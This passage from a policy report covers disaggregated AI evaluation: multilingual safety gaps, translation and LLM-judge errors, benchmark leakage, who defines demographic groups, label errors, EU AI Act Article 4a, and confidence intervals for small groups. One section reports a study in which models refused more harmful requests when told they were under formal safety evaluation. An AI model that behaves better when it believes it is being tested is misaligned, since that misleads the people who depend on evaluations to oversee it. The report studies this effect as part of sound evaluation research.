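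The team also examined what developers disclosed about 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Developers reported no multilingual benchmark for about a third of them, and reported a multilingual safety evaluation for only four: Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and Command A and Tiny Aya from Cohere. The audit also included models from OpenAI and Google, but neither company reported a multilingual safety evaluation for them. Even fewer releases may have a separate published safety result for each language, since a single score that combines languages also counts as a multilingual evaluation.

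Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 merges its results for seven languages, but the merged figures still limit how high the rate of harmful responses could have been in any one language. The bare model gave harmful responses to 5.33% of requests. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, the rate could have been as high as 37% in one language and zero in the other six. On claude.ai the overall rate was 0.47%, so under the same assumption no language could have been above about 3.3%. A regulator could reasonably accept a merged figure when the overall rate is that low and the languages have equal weight, and ask for separate results otherwise. These limits apply only to the seven languages tested.

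The audit of releases does not cover the newest models, such as those in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so current practice may be better than in the releases it covers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have users in far more languages than the audited safety results cover.

### How translation changes a test

Asking a model the same question in two languages requires translation, which is now often done by language models. Their own safety training may lead them to refuse to translate a harmful request, or to soften it. When Al Sahili and colleagues used OpenAI's models to translate sensitive conversations and safety prompts, 978 of 6,820 translations (about one in seven) failed the researchers' checks the first time. Some failures were refusals, and others were formatting errors or missing messages. After repeated repairs, four translations still failed.

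An evaluator who dropped translation failures without reporting them could create a gap between languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 English requests, and the translator refuses to translate the 14 most blatant requests, all of which the model refused in English. If the model behaves the same way in Hindi, it gives 10 harmful answers to the remaining 86 requests, so its harmful response rate is 11.6% in Hindi, compared with 10% in English.

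A translation can also pass every formatting check and still be wrong. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 1.2% of the translations they audited were still in English. In the joint exercise, an English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used an ordinary word for copying. A model that helped in Malay but refused in English might have been responding to a more innocent request. One Telugu prompt asked about a pupil at a Japanese school, and a model misread the pupil's name as part of the school's name. It then declined to answer on privacy grounds, which looked like a proper refusal.

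Even when a prompt is well translated, the model may answer in another language. One of the two models in the joint exercise answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. When prompted in Cantonese, one model replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. Such answers may be safe, but an English answer is of little use to someone who reads only Telugu. Some of the Telugu answers made no sense, and annotators marked many of these harmless for that reason. A good safety score in a language therefore does not prove that the product is usable in that language.

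Most multilingual tests have these weaknesses because most are translations. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in each dataset separately and found that 56% of these language-dataset pairs were translated from English, 36% were written by people directly in the language, and the rest were partly adapted. The benchmarks that covered the most languages relied most on translation, while those written by local speakers covered few languages. Nearly all the safety gaps described here were also measured with translated prompts.

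A translated test also keeps the assumptions of whoever wrote the English version. The Farsi team noted that its prompts were in formal Farsi, but people may well write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models are as safe in informal Farsi.

### Judges that miss harm in some languages

Human reviewers are expensive, so evaluators increasingly have one language model judge another's answers. If the judge misses more harmful answers in one language than in another, the tested model will look safer in that language than it is.

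Vij and colleagues measured how often the judge's labels differed from those of human annotators. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%, Mandarin at 10.6%, Farsi at 8.9%, French at 8.3% and Korean at 6.7%. In Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay it was 5% or less. This ranking doesn't fit the common claim that judges are weakest in low-resource languages. Differences between the annotators may explain part of the ranking. Some disagreements were less serious than others. In French, the judge and the humans agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, and differed more often on whether it counted as a refusal.

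In Japanese, the errors were serious. The Japanese team published a full comparison for 400 prompts on privacy, crime and intellectual property:

| | Harmful response rate, human annotators | Harmful response rate, model judge | Harmful answers the judge missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20.3% | 10.3% | 40 of 81 |
| Model 2 | 7.5% | 2.8% | 19 of 30 |

The judge never labelled an answer harmful when the human annotators found it acceptable, so all its errors on harm made the models look safer. It missed about half of one model's harmful answers and nearly two-thirds of the other's, so doubling its harm rates for Japanese would not correct the results for both. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts when labelling. If that influenced them, the real rate of disagreement is probably higher than the measured one.

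The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. Both models refused when asked in English how to run an advertising campaign with a faked video of a brand's spokesperson. When asked in Telugu, one of them gave step-by-step instructions with a short ethical note at the end, and the judge accepted the answer because of the note. Another prompt was about what to do if a neighbour is making unlicensed firearms. The English answer was to avoid the neighbour and tell the authorities. The Farsi answer was to talk to the neighbour directly, and the judge accepted that too.

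Human judgments are also inconsistent. The French annotator thought an answer about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to help a wrongdoer, while the English annotator thought a very similar answer was not. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes reversed their own decisions on a second reading. This inconsistency probably doesn't explain most of the gaps, since Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

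A judge that agrees with human reviewers in one language may not agree with them in another. Garg and colleagues had a native speaker of each Indian language check 320 of their judge's labels. In most of the languages the speaker and the judge agreed closely, but the Telugu speaker rejected 68 labels, about one in five. Four prompts accounted for 46 of those disagreements, so a few ambiguous questions may have caused them rather than the judge's ability in Telugu. A company that reports results by language would also need to report the judge's agreement with human reviewers by language.

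### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Developers train language models on internet text, which may include the questions and answers of published benchmarks. A model that can solve 70% of a set of mathematics problems in any language, but has memorised the answers to half of the rest in English, would score 85% in English and 70% in Swahili. The whole gap would come from memorisation. Leaked benchmark answers can also narrow a gap. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models exposed to an English test can get inflated scores on translations of it.

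To look for leaks, the team had a language model write nine paraphrases of each question and compared the scores of seven recent models on the original and reworded versions. A model that does noticeably better on the original wording was probably trained on it. The team found signs of leakage in 67.9% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X, an older test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in 45.5% for MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. The figure was 1.7% for Global MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Anthropic's card calls GMMLU.

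In a second check, the models had to pick the original question from a set that included reworded versions, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On MGSM, they picked correctly 44.0% of the time in English and 29.6% in other languages. English scores may therefore be more inflated by leakage, which would make the gaps between languages look larger than they are. However, Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that the check works less well in low-resource languages, because the model that wrote the alternatives was weaker in them. Less evidence of leakage in those languages might only reflect this weakness in the check.

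Another problem with safety tests is that a model may behave better when it can tell someone is testing it. Garg and colleagues gave their four models 199 harmful requests in each of the six languages, sometimes with a note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. The note raised the refusal rate by an average of 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. Across all six languages, the average rise was 13.8 points, compared with 2.5 points for a note saying only that the company logged responses to improve its service.

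With the test note, refusal rates in the Indian languages were level with those in English, so they must have been about four points lower without it. An evaluator whose prompts were obviously a test might find no gap between English and Hindi, even though Hindi speakers got more harmful answers in ordinary use. The note also made the models refuse more harmless requests, raising the rate from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages but by only 1.1 points in English.

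The experiment measured how models react when told about a test, not whether they recognise one unprompted or do so more readily in some languages than in others. If recognition does vary by language, it could widen or narrow the gaps between languages. The study also left out the largest models and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, so the size of the effect in leading products is unknown.

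### Why region is a separate question

Speakers of the same language can live in many countries and may need different things from the same system. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and has become much rarer in parts of the West. If a developer translates an English set of health questions into Hindi, the test may include little about the symptoms and treatment of tuberculosis, because the people who wrote it had no particular reason to ask. The model could score well in Hindi without showing that it can answer questions many Indian patients have.

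Testing in English would not solve the problem, since many people in India use English. A breakdown by language puts an English speaker in Delhi in the same group as one in Ohio. To separate the effects of language and region, an evaluator could ask both general and local questions in both languages. The results might look like this:

| Language of the question | General health questions | Questions about tuberculosis care in India |
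|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 70% |
| Hindi | 93% | 68% |

In this invented example, scores differ by two points between the languages and by 25 points between the sets of questions. More Hindi training data might close the smaller gap without narrowing the larger one. A developer who saw only the first column would conclude that the product was nearly as good for Indian patients as for American ones.

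The right answer to a question can also depend on where the person lives. A persistent cough is more likely to mean tuberculosis in a country where the disease is common, so a doctor in Delhi may reasonably give different advice from a doctor in Ohio. A regional test must include the patient's location in the prompt, or check whether the model's response requests it.

The same problem arises in safety tests, because laws differ between countries. In the joint exercise, the Canadian team wrote its prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada at the start of 2016. In countries where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, it runs until the end of 2035. The same answer in the same language could therefore help someone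 break the law in one country but not in another.

Local people can help evaluators find the questions that a translated test leaves out. Bhatia and colleagues describe Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with India's community health workers. The workers told the developers which terms people use when they ask about health and how long they want answers to be. The New Delhi commitments, launched in February 2026 as voluntary pledges for AI companies, also call for evaluation across languages, cultures and real-world uses.

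Scores on locally written questions cannot be compared directly across countries, because one country's set may be harder than another's. A regulator that wants both comparability and local relevance would have to ask for two results in each place, one on a common set of translated questions and one on questions that local people wrote.

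## Who chooses the groups and how cases are sorted into them

Every gap described so far is between groups that someone chose before the test. Ginjala and colleagues could show that Whisper performs poorly on Indian accents only because Common Voice volunteers can state their accent. A breakdown cannot show how badly a system serves a group if nobody lists that group or nobody can tell which test cases belong to it. A rule on disaggregated reporting therefore has to specify who chooses the groups and how cases are assigned to them.

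A regulator could take the list from existing laws or statistics, leave it to developers, ask the people affected, or have an algorithm search for badly served groups. Each of these tends to leave someone out:

| Source of the list | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|
| Anti-discrimination law | Traits the law does not protect, such as income |
| Official statistics | People who fit none of the official categories, and traits the state does not record |
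| Developers | Groups that bring in little revenue or are hard to get data on |
| Affected communities | People with no organisation to represent them |
| Search algorithms | Traits missing from the data, and very small groups |

### Lists from law and official statistics

Anti-discrimination law is an obvious place to start, because a gap between legally protected groups may be unlawful. Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not income. Barocas and colleagues cite a test of six object-recognition programs on photographs of household items from fifty countries. All six were substantially less accurate on items from lower-income countries and households. A company that compared results only across the traits in Article 19 could have missed this gap.

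Laws also tend to name traits without dividing them into groups. A company required to report results by "racial or ethnic origin" must still decide whether to report results for Arab users separately. Companies usually borrow their categories from official statistics, where the categories change over time.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the categories for federal data. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces them to 1977, when there were four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and a separate question about Hispanic origin. Agencies were to record people of mixed descent under whichever category best matched how their community saw them. In 1997 OMB split Asians and Pacific Islanders into two categories, let people choose more than one race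 and made self-identification the preferred method. In March 2024 it merged the questions on race and Hispanic origin and added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, which made seven in all. OMB's notice (2024) also requires agencies to collect more detail than these seven categories provide unless they obtain an exemption.

The Data Foundation's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* explains that the 1997 categories count people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as White. Suppose a company tests a speech recogniser on 1,000 people counted as White, 50 of them of Middle Eastern descent. The recogniser gets 25% of words wrong for those 50 and 5% wrong for the other 950. If everyone speaks the same number of words, the company would report a 6% error rate for White speakers under the 1997 categories, but under the 2024 categories it would report 5% for White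 speakers and 25% for Middle Eastern or North African speakers.

The 2024 categories may never come into full use. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that Trump administration officials were reviewing them, and OMB has since given agencies until March 2027 to submit plans for adopting them. In May 2026 the Census Bureau went back to the 1997 categories for its main annual survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). In September the bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census and all later ones. It argues that questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" should not distort the count.

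Employers' data on race and sex may also become unavailable. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted in July to advance a proposal to stop collecting this data, which covers about 50 million employees. New York City's rule on automated hiring tools takes its categories from the reports employers file with the commission.

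A rule that refers to the current official list would inherit all these changes, while a rule with its own list would slowly become outdated. A regulator can reduce the disruption by requiring companies to collect detailed answers and merge them only when reporting. Companies can then regroup the answers when the list changes, which they could not do if they had recorded only the merged categories.

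Some countries' statistics omit certain traits, as in France, where the census does not ask about race or ethnicity. Researchers there often use the parents' country of birth instead, which misses people whose families arrived two or more generations ago.

### Official languages

A European rule could conveniently take its language groups from the EU's 24 official languages. These include Maltese, with about half a million speakers, but not Catalan, which has several million. They also exclude Arabic, Turkish and Ukrainian, though millions of EU residents speak them. India's constitution lists 22 languages, including Sanskrit, which had about 25,000 native speakers in the 2011 census, but not Bhili, which had more than ten million.

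Languages without a standard written form are hard to test even when a regulator lists them. Moroccan Arabic and Swiss German have no standard spelling, so two testers might write the same prompt differently. Sign languages have no widely used written form, so a test in one needs video of people signing.

A regulator might instead require results for every language with a certain number of users. That would bring in Catalan and Arabic. But if a chatbot is nearly useless in Bhili, Bhili speakers will use it in Hindi or not at all, and the company's figures will show almost no demand for Bhili. Some online platforms also do not record users' languages. Counts of the people who live in a country would be a better basis than counts of a product's users.

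### How companies choose

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied how developers choose groups when no rule specifies which to use. They worked with 33 people at three technology companies, from ten teams whose products included chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. They interviewed a manager from each team, and seven teams then attended two 90-minute workshops to plan a disaggregated evaluation of their own product. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so these teams were probably more interested in the subject than most.

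Each team named more groups than it could test, so its members had to rank them. The ranking caused more argument than any other part of the workshops. Many wanted to start with the groups that would suffer most from errors, but few had any process for consulting them, so they relied on their own impressions. Some proposed multiplying the severity of a harm by the number of users affected, which favours large groups over small ones that may be worse off.

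Three of the seven teams gave weight to how easily they could fix a problem. One participant mentioned British English as a gap the team could close quickly, although such software serves other groups worse. Others considered publicity. One participant ranked African American English high partly because its speakers' complaints might go viral, a criterion that doesn't help people whose complaints reach few readers.

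Markets also influenced the choice of groups. Almost every team said its company ranked countries and languages into tiers to set which got a product first, usually starting with English in North America. For the fraud detection team, the companies that ran the payment platforms decided how to measure success. The team had not consulted the people whose payments it might wrongly block.

The participants knew this was unsatisfactory. One complained that there was "almost like an infinite list of factors" and wanted a company-wide list of groups that every team had to consider. Teams could set priorities within the list but would have to explain why they left any group out. A regulator's list could serve the same purpose, and at least some of the people applying it might welcome it.

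The study is from 2021 and covers only three companies, but the more recent interviews by Reuel and colleagues also suggest that developers choose much of what they test based on business priorities.

### Groups that people and algorithms find

People who use a system often know of differences that no official list contains, as India's community health workers did when they helped to develop Samiksha. Several participants in the study by Madaio and colleagues wanted this kind of help, both from people who had lived with the problem and from academic experts. But a regulator that relies on consultation will hear mostly from groups that have an organisation and the time to respond. Two communities may also divide people up so differently that their results cannot be compared.

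Consultation also cannot cover every combination of traits, because the number grows too fast. Suppose a rule covers 2 sexes, 7 ethnic groups, 5 age bands and 24 languages. The number of cells, each combining one value of every trait, is:

2 × 7 × 5 × 24 = 1,680

This leaves out broader groups such as "women" or "Maltese speakers over 65". To count those as well, add one option to each trait for "any", multiply again, and subtract the one combination that includes everybody:

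(3 × 8 × 6 × 25) − 1 = 3,599

If people can choose several ethnic groups, as the US categories allow, the ethnicity question has 127 possible answers instead of 7, and the number of cells rises to 30,480. Even if each person could choose only one group, a test with 10,000 people would average about six people per cell, and most cells would have far fewer because people are not spread evenly across languages.

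Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed having an algorithm search these groups. Their title refers to systems that look fair for each trait alone but are unfair to combinations of traits, like the invented face classifier that erred only on darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The developer first chooses the traits and the kinds of group the algorithm may form from them. The algorithm then looks for the group with the largest "violation", which for wrongly flagged people is roughly:

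violation = group's share of the people who should not be flagged × difference between the group's false alarm rate and the overall rate

If the largest violation exceeds a limit, a second algorithm adjusts the system to reduce it, and the search starts again. The process stops when the search finds no group above the limit.

Multiplying by the group's share keeps the algorithm from reacting to differences among a few people, which are often due to chance. It also discounts small groups that really are badly served. Suppose the limit is 0.5 percentage points. A group with 30% of the people and a false alarm rate 3 points above average has a violation of 0.9, so the algorithm acts. A group with 2% of the people and a rate 20 points above average has a violation of only 0.4, so the algorithm does not act.

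Someone still has to choose the limit, the type of error to measure and the traits to search. If the data do not record disability, the algorithm cannot form a group of disabled people. Kearns and colleagues also proved that the search can be computationally very hard in the worst case, so in practice developers use approximate searches, which can miss a badly served group. The groups found may also be difficult to describe, because they can depend on a weighted mix of many traits. A developer can use such a group to improve a system, but a customer would struggle to tell whether they belonged to it. For public reporting, an algorithmic search is probably most useful as a supplement to a fixed list, suggesting groups to add next time.

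### Social categories and observable traits

A tester also has to decide what kind of trait to group people by. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin tone, while NIST's 2019 test of face recognition used race, sex, age and country of birth. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a choice between social categories, such as race and gender, and observable traits, such as skin tone and hairstyle.

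Definitions of race and gender vary by country and period. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* calls its racial categories "socio-political constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically. But race and gender affect how people are treated throughout their lives, and discrimination law mostly uses these categories. A higher error rate for an already disadvantaged group can also add to its disadvantage.

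Observable traits are often closer to what the system processes, since a camera records light reflected from skin, not a person's ancestry. The tester doesn't have to decide anybody's race, and a scale of skin tones can mean the same in Brazil as in Sweden. But the boundaries can be arbitrary, such as the length at which hair stops being "short", and the results do not show which social groups are worse off. If the tester uses skin tone as a substitute for race, the difficulties of defining race return, because people of any one race have a wide range of skin tones.

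Suppose a face recogniser fails on 10% of people with long hair and 2% of people with short hair, whatever their gender. If 80% of women and 10% of men have long hair, it fails on 8.4% of women and 2.8% of men. An engineer would need the breakdown by hair length to know what to fix, while a regulator would need the breakdown by gender to know that women bore most of the failures. Barocas and colleagues consider it reasonable to attribute such a gap to gender even though hair length is the cause, because the link between gender and hair length is not an accident of the data.

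Speech recognition results can likewise be grouped by race or by dialect. Koenecke and colleagues found lower error rates for Black speakers with fewer dialect features, which suggests that dialect is nearer to the cause than race. But a company that reported only by dialect would not have shown that its Black customers were getting worse transcripts. A rule meant to prevent discrimination should require results by social category, and also by observable trait where the trait might plausibly explain a gap.

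### How a case gets its label

Once the groups are listed, someone has to decide which group each case belongs to. Asking people is usually the best method for race, ethnicity or gender, and US federal policy has preferred it since 1997. But most existing datasets don't include these answers, and testers generally can't contact the people in them. Some people will also decline to answer.

Evaluators who use official records don't have to ask people which groups they belong to, but the records contain what an authority once decided about a person. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an identity document that lists a gender the person does not identify with.

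Testers can also pay annotators to label the people in photographs or recordings. This works better for some traits than others. A dermatologist can assign a skin type on a standard scale, as one did for Buolamwini and Gebru. An annotator who guesses someone's race or gender from a photograph may be wrong, and also imposes an identity on someone who had no say.

The remaining option is to infer the label from other information. To check lenders for discrimination, US financial regulators have estimated borrowers' race from their surname and neighbourhood. Suppose half of the people with a borrower's surname are Black and half are white. The borrower lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 40 of every million Black Americans and 10 of every million white Americans. If people with this surname are spread around the country like others of their race, the borrower is four times as likely to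 be Black as white. The estimated probability that the borrower is Black therefore rises from 50% to 80%.

This method needs census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods, so it would become less accurate if the census stopped asking about race. It is also often wrong about individuals. If a tester labels people as Black when their estimated probability of being Black is 80%, about one in five of those labels will be wrong.

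Mistakes like these usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a system has an error rate of 20% for group A and 10% for group B, the test includes 1,000 people from each, and the tester mislabels 20% of each group at random. The people labelled A are then 800 from group A, with 160 errors, and 200 from group B, with 20 errors, so their measured error rate is 18%. By the same reasoning, the measured rate for those labelled B is 12%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to six.

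The smaller group suffers more when the groups differ in size, because mislabelled people from the large group swamp it:

| Test | Labelled A | Labelled B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 1,000 from each group, 20% of labels wrong | 18% | 12% | 6 points |
| 100 from A and 900 from B, 10% of labels wrong | 15% | 10.1% | 4.9 points |

In the last row, only one label in ten is wrong, but the measured gap shrinks by half because 90 of the 180 people labelled A belong to group B.

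When the groups are equal in size and a share m of each is mislabelled at random, the measured gap is (1 − 2m) times the true gap. A tester who knows m can correct for this. If m is 0.2 and the measured gap is 6 points, the true gap is 6 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 10 points. A company could estimate m by asking a sample of people how they identify and comparing their answers with the labels.

The correction fails if the mistakes are not random. An annotator who identifies Indian accents by ear will tend to miss people with mild ones, and a speech recogniser probably makes fewer errors with those speakers. The people labelled as Indian would then be those with the strongest accents, and the gap could look larger than it is.

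Random mistakes in group labels are common, and they make a product look fairer than it is. A company that has to publish the gaps between groups therefore has little reason to improve its labels. Any rule that requires results by group should also require the company to state how it assigned the labels and how often a check found them wrong.

### People who do not want to be counted

Barocas and colleagues point out that some people may not want a disaggregated evaluation, even if it would reveal that a system serves them badly. A dataset that records who belongs to a group can be dangerous. Dutch population registers recorded people's religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. People without legal residence, or gay people in countries that punish homosexuality, have similar reasons to stay off such lists today.

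The Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank founded by the current director of OMB, objects to official racial categories themselves, which it argues are the foundation for discrimination by the state. Talking Points Memo quotes it as describing the 2024 categories as "a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race." On this view, finer data mainly leads to more grievances and more programmes that treat people differently by race.

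Paul Starr, coeditor of *The American Prospect*, replied in a commentary that Grossi summarises: "Suppressing data about race will not suppress racism itself." His best example is Anne Case and Angus Deaton's finding that death rates had risen among white adults without a college education. Without data on race, Starr argues, many people would have assumed that most of those deaths were among minorities.

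Starr's reply is a stronger argument against abolishing the categories than against letting individuals stay out of a dataset. Refusing to be counted does not protect people from a biased AI system, which may reject their loan applications whether or not anyone records their ethnicity, but it may protect them from misuse of a list. Testers can often respect that refusal by recruiting willing participants instead of labelling a company's users. The Fair-Speech dataset, for example, came from paid participants who described their own backgrounds, so a developer can test a speech recogniser on their recordings without learning any customer's ethnicity.

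However, volunteers may not be typical. If the people who refuse are those a system serves worst, the measured gap will be too small. A regulator should at least require testers to report how many people declined, and should let groups at particular risk have a say in whether the test goes ahead.

### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

European privacy law makes some of these tests difficult. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations from using "special category" data, which includes racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and political opinions. To find out whether a hiring tool is worse for Roma applicants, for example, a company needs to know which applicants are Roma. Disability usually counts as health data. Age, sex and language are not on the list, so a company can test by those traits under the ordinary rules for personal data.

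Developers had run into this conflict well before the AI Act. Madaio and colleagues found that companies' privacy rules kept several teams from getting any demographic data about users. Some considered asking coworkers for their data instead, but one participant pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us".

The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending or deciding on benefits. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), widened that exception. The legislators reasoned that bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system, or arise in systems outside the high-risk category. They gave the example of scoring tools that public bodies use to assess applications for permits and licences.

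The new exception, the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers of any AI system or model can now use special category data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For those the original exception did not cover, the bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Everyone who relies on the article has to meet these conditions:

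- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse and applies state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation).
- Only authorised people can see the data, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
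- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a gives permission but imposes no duty to test, and it states this explicitly for the newly covered organisations. Providers of high-risk systems will have a duty to look for bias, but the Omnibus postponed it to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a company can lawfully avoid finding its gaps by not using the data.

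Two of the safeguards could also make disaggregated results harder to verify. The ban on access by other parties appears to prevent a company from giving its labelled data to an independent auditor, though an auditor may be able to work inside the company. Once the company deletes the data, as it must, nobody may be able to rerun the test, so a regulator would have to verify the results before then. The company can still publish error rates by group, since a rate for a reasonably large group does not identify anyone.

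In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which represents national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the proposal. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that they supported the wider exception but wanted strict limits on it, because EU law forbids the use of such data in principle. In their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned that simpler administration must not weaken fundamental rights. The adopted text partly addresses this concern with its test of strict necessity.

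European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, opposed the change. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), its joint paper with Amnesty International and others, argues that the exception will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The groups consider pseudonymisation too weak because AI tools can now often identify the people behind the codes. They also object that systems outside the high-risk category escape most of the AI Act's duties, which makes misuse harder to spot. This gap is only partial, because the GDPR still applies to these systems and data protection authorities can enforce it.

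Disability groups are in a harder position because they want both the testing and the privacy. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, the European Disability Forum (EDF) argues that companies must find and correct bias against disabled people, but objects that Article 4a lets them use health data without consent. In practice, an organisation would often decide for itself whether it needed the data and how much. Article 4a requires it to record its reasons so that an authority can check them afterwards, but nobody has to approve the decision beforehand. EDF also worries that people could supply data unpaid and have no control over products that others profit from. A sign language dataset, for example, contains people's faces and movements, and a dataset of atypical speech contains their voices. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked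 legislators to exclude children's data from Article 4a.

Part of this conflict is avoidable. The GDPR also allows developers to use special category data with a person's explicit consent, so a developer of speech software can recruit and pay disabled speakers without relying on Article 4a. This would answer the forum's objections about consent and payment, and it suits products that can be tested with volunteers. Consent works less well for a hiring or lending tool that has to be tested on real applications. An applicant may not feel free to refuse an employer, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree. Article 4a is easiest to defend in cases like these, where the decision matters a great deal to the applicant and volunteers cannot stand in for the people affected.

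## Why small groups give uncertain results

A company with legal access to sensitive data and accurate labels may still have too few cases to draw firm conclusions about some groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses the records of 5,000 diabetes patients to test a program that selects people for extra care after they leave hospital. The records include 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Sorting all the patients by gender, age and ethnicity produces 32 groups, nearly half of which have fewer than 25 patients.

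Some measures use only part of a group. For example, an evaluator measuring how often the program overlooks patients who soon return to hospital can use only the patients who did return. A group of six women may include one such patient or none.

### How precisely a test measures a rate

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from all possible questions an evaluator might have asked. If a chatbot would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, a test of 100 questions will rarely give exactly 80 right answers. One draw might give 85 and another 74. The standard error is the typical size of these chance differences.

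Its formula follows from the way a test is scored. Each answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance between the score and p, is:

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

If the n cases are independent, their variances add up to n × p(1 − p). Dividing the total score by n to get an average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p) / n. The standard error is the square root of that:

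standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In a large test, about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate puts the measured one into the formula, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval:

measured rate ± 1.96 × standard error

If a system scores 80% on a group of 100 cases, the standard error is 4 points and the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either side of the score. With 25 cases, it extends about 16 points either side, from roughly 64% to 96%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

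The n in the formula is the number of cases in the group, not in the whole test, so adding 10,000 English questions does not make the Hindi result more precise. The interval also accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, so a bad translation or a lenient judge can put the true rate well outside it.

### Where the simple formula fails

The approximation is unreliable for small tests and for rates close to 0% or 100%. If a chatbot gets all 25 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though the chatbot could still get other questions wrong. With 24 right, the interval extends to 104%.

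The trouble comes from using the measured rate to calculate the standard error, since in a small test the measured rate may be far from the true one. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. It tries every possible true rate, calculates the standard error from that rate, and keeps the rates for which the measured result would lie within 1.96 standard errors. If r is the measured rate and z is 1.96, the ends of the Wilson interval are:

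(r + z²/2n ± z × √((r(1 − r) + z²/4n) / n)) / (1 + z²/n)

*CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark for language models, uses this formula for its error bars. The two methods compare as follows:

| Right answers | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% |
| 20 of 25 | 64% to 96% | 61% to 91% |
| 24 of 25 | 88% to 104% | 80% to 99% |
| 25 of 25 | 100% to 100% | 87% to 100% |

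*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the simple formula that Miller recommended on simulated tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The simple formula works well for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but disaggregated reporting splits one large test into many small ones, so Wilson or Bayesian intervals are the safer default.

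### How many cases it takes to compare two groups

The gap between two groups is less certain than either group's rate, because chance affects both. With n cases in each group:

standard error of the gap = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

Evaluators usually call a gap statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When there is no real gap, this happens about 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when there is a real gap of a given size. For 80% power, the real gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, because 80% of results land above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true value. Solving for n gives:

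n per group = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For accuracies of 90% and 85%, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 cases per group. The required number rises quickly as the gap narrows:

| True rates in the two groups | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 75% accuracy | 97 |
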